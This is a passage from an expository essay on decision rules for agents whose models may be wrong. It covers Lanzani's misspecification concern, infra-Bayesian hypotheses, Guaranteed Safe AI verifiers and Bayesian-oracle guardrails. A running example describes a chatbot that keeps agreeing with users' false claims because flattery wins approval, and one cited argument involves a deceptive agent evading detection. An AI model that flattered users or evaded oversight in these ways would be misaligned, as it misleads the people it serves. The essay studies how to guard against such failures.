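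Another approach is to judge learning rules by the rewards they lead to. He and Libgober cite results by Massari and Newton that learning rules other than Bayes' rule can lead to higher rewards, and that aiming for a combination of accuracy and reward can improve both. But estimating the reward of an untried action requires either some data on that action or a trustworthy model.

### Becoming cautious as the fit gets worse

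An agent can also keep its class and trust it less when it fits badly. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025), describes an agent that imagines an adversary who can make each hypothesis's predictions worse, but has to pay for every departure from them. The agent values action $a$ at

$$\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,\min_{P}\left[\,E_P(\text{reward}) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,KL\big(P \,\|\, Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big)\right],$$

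where $\mu(\theta)$ is the current weight of hypothesis $\theta$, $P$ is the adversary's choice and $\lambda$ is the agent's concern about misspecification. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, departures are very expensive for the adversary, and the agent maximises expected reward in the usual way. When $\lambda$ is very large, the agent plans for the worst outcome that its hypotheses consider possible.

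In Lanzani's rule, $\lambda$ is the log-likelihood ratio divided by $ct$, where $t$ is the number of observations and $c$ is a constant that sets how easily the agent becomes concerned about misspecification. The agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian when its model class fits the data well and becomes cautious when the class keeps fitting poorly.

Lanzani proved that with a suitable $c$, this rule has two properties. First, the agent's long-run average reward is at most slightly below what it could guarantee by choosing the action whose worst outcome is best. An ordinary Bayesian agent with a misspecified class can do worse. Second, if the class is almost right, caution reduces the agent's reward very little, apart from losses that a correctly specified agent can also suffer, like those of the gambler who gave up on the better machine. If concern grows much faster or much slower than in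 this rule, the agent loses one of these properties in some decision problems.

The rule still depends on assumptions. The agent judges how well its class of models fits by comparing it with a wider set of possibilities. The main theorem requires that set to include the truth, although Lanzani found that a weaker condition is enough. Each action must also have the same outcome probabilities every time, and the agent considers only its immediate reward.

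The first guarantee doesn't help the chatbot, because users can give either reply a thumbs-down, so neither reply guarantees more than zero. Caution doesn't change its choice either, because it lowers the value of both replies but always leaves the one with higher predicted approval ahead. With $\theta = 0.56$, the chatbot keeps agreeing however cautious it is. Caution can help only if there is a safer option. If the chatbot could ask a neutral question that always earned half a point, it would prefer to do so once $\lambda$ exceeded 0.48.

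Caution can correct some mistakes and worsen others. A worker who confuses average and marginal tax rates works too hard. Lanzani's rule makes the worker wary of a tax bill that their model cannot explain, so they work less. A buyer who overlooks the link between price and quality offers too little, and the same rule lowers the offer further because offering nothing is the only choice with a certain result.

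The agent may also keep switching between policies indefinitely. In Lanzani's example, a central bank can follow a conservative or an aggressive policy, and its model doesn't account for the aggressive one making inflation more variable. The model fits the conservative policy's results well, so the bank worries less that the model is wrong and switches to the aggressive policy. The fit then gets worse, and the bank's worry grows until it switches back.

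### Hypotheses that leave something open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented their approach, infra-Bayesianism, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability for every outcome of every action, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can give a set of probability distributions without specifying which one applies. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot whose hypotheses can describe objects with precise probabilities and people with a range of possible behaviour, which may even change in response to the robot.

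Under a hypothesis $h$, the value of action $a$ is its expected reward in the worst case that $h$ allows:

$$v_h(a) = \min_{P \in h(a)} E_P(\text{reward}).$$

The agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open, and it still learns from data which hypotheses hold. It therefore doesn't have to prepare for every conceivable disaster, because it can learn a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on a disaster's probability.

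Let $V$ be the value of the best action under a true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy proved that for certain classes of hypotheses, including one in which rewards are linear, an agent can earn a total of at least $TV$ minus roughly $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Any average shortfall per round therefore shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. This holds even if the environment changes from round to round or reacts to the agent's past behaviour, as long as it stays within the set the hypothesis allows.

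The hypothesis class must still contain a true hypothesis, as *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) states explicitly. However, that hypothesis does not have to describe the whole world. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true but usually gives a weaker guarantee.

The chatbot can meet the guarantee while flattering users who prefer honesty. Suppose its hypotheses allow approval of agreement to be up to 20 points away from $\theta$, and approval of correction up to 20 points away from $1-\theta$. The hypothesis $\theta = 0.4$ is then true of users who approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 80% of the time. In the worst case this hypothesis allows, agreement earns 20% approval and correction earns 40%, so $V = 0.4$. A chatbot that always agrees gets 60% approval from these users, which is well above the guarantee.

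A more useful addition to the class would be the hypothesis that users approve of at least 75% of corrections, with no claim about agreement. This hypothesis is also true, and it raises $V$ to 0.75. To average 0.75 in the long run, the chatbot could agree with false claims at most a quarter of the time. The designers would not have to describe everything users like, but they would have to think of including a separate claim about correction.

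Computing what to do can be very hard. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one for a special case, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the action to the average outcome. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so those cases probably have no efficient algorithm.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind. In their main test, one slot machine paid out 70% of the time and another 30%. In some worlds, the better machine also carried a small risk of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a definite one.

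When 99% of worlds were risky, a catastrophe occurred in 4% of the infra-Bayesian agent's runs and in 65% of the runs of a Bayesian agent that started 99% sure it was safe. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse machine in nearly every round, and its median loss compared with the best policy was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

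The test compares caution with a bad prior. Because the Bayesian agents' hypothesis class included both safe and risky worlds, the results do not show how either kind of agent performs when its class omits the true world.

In another test, one machine's payout rate could be from 30% to 70% and the other's from 40% to 80%, with new rates every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second machine, whose rate was never below 40%. It would have done this even if the first had paid better for a long time. This makes sense if an opponent sets the rates, but is wasteful if nobody does.

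### Safety guarantees that rely on a model

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework for giving AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

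Xu and colleagues object that if the world model is misspecified, a system with such a proof could still be catastrophic in reality. They add that the proof covers a fixed policy, while an agent that keeps learning may drift into a bad equilibrium after it is verified.

The first objection holds for the verifier's model, but Xu and colleagues illustrate it with a deceptive agent that underestimates its risk of detection. That agent's belief would affect the proof only if the verifier shared it. Designers can build the verifier's model separately and have other people check it. The second objection applies to systems that keep learning, and designers could address it by freezing the policy or verifying the learning process too.

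Xu and colleagues propose to call a system safe only if none of its rationalizable actions is unsafe. This definition covers learning, but it also depends on a correct model, because someone has to know the true probabilities of the outcomes to work out which actions are rationalizable. For the chatbot, this means knowing whether users approve of more than half of corrections and less than half of flattery.

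Dalrymple and colleagues state the guarantee relative to the world model, so they do not claim that it holds when the model is wrong. Leaving uncertain quantities unspecified, as infra-Bayesian hypotheses do, can make the model more reliable. Dalrymple has also given examples of uncertainty that a single set of probabilities cannot express, which Kosoy and Pathak cite in support of their approach. If the world model allows any sensor failure rate from 0% to 5%, the proof has to cover every rate in that range. The proof still gives no protection if the true rate is 8%, and if the range is wide enough, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful system.

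*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) offers a second proposal, a guardrail that considers many hypotheses about the world instead of relying on a single model. It blocks an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts too much risk. The difficulty is deciding which hypotheses are still plausible. If the data come from a hypothesis with prior weight $\pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior weight never falls below $\delta\pi$, because the expected value of the reciprocal of this weight does not rise from one observation to the next. A guardrail that uses the highest risk predicted by any hypothesis with at least this posterior weight will therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, never underestimate the true risk.

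This protection makes the guardrail very cautious. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a thousand and $\delta$ is 1%, the threshold is one in 100,000. As many as 100,000 hypotheses could have that much weight, and the guardrail blocks an action if even one of them predicts harm. The designers also have to guess $\pi$, since they don't know which hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues list the problems they would still have to solve before such a guardrail could be practical.

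The guarantee no longer holds if the true hypothesis is not in the class. For example, a guardrail whose hypotheses all put a risk at 5% or less will never report a higher risk, even if the true risk is 30%.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader design called Scientist AI, which would generate theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions, without pursuing goals of its own. A system that can invent theories can consider many more of them than one with a fixed list, so it is more likely to find one that predicts well.

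A theory can predict well on average and still badly underestimate a rare harm. Suppose a type of action causes serious harm once in a thousand times, and the system's best theory puts the risk at one in a million. The KL divergence is only about 0.006 per action, so it takes about 780 actions on average for the evidence against the theory to reach 100 to one. The chance of at least one harm in that many actions is 54%. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the harm itself, since each safe action is almost equally likely under both risks. A guardrail that has to prevent the first accident therefore needs evidence from other sources, such as simulations, small-scale tests or accidents involving similar systems.
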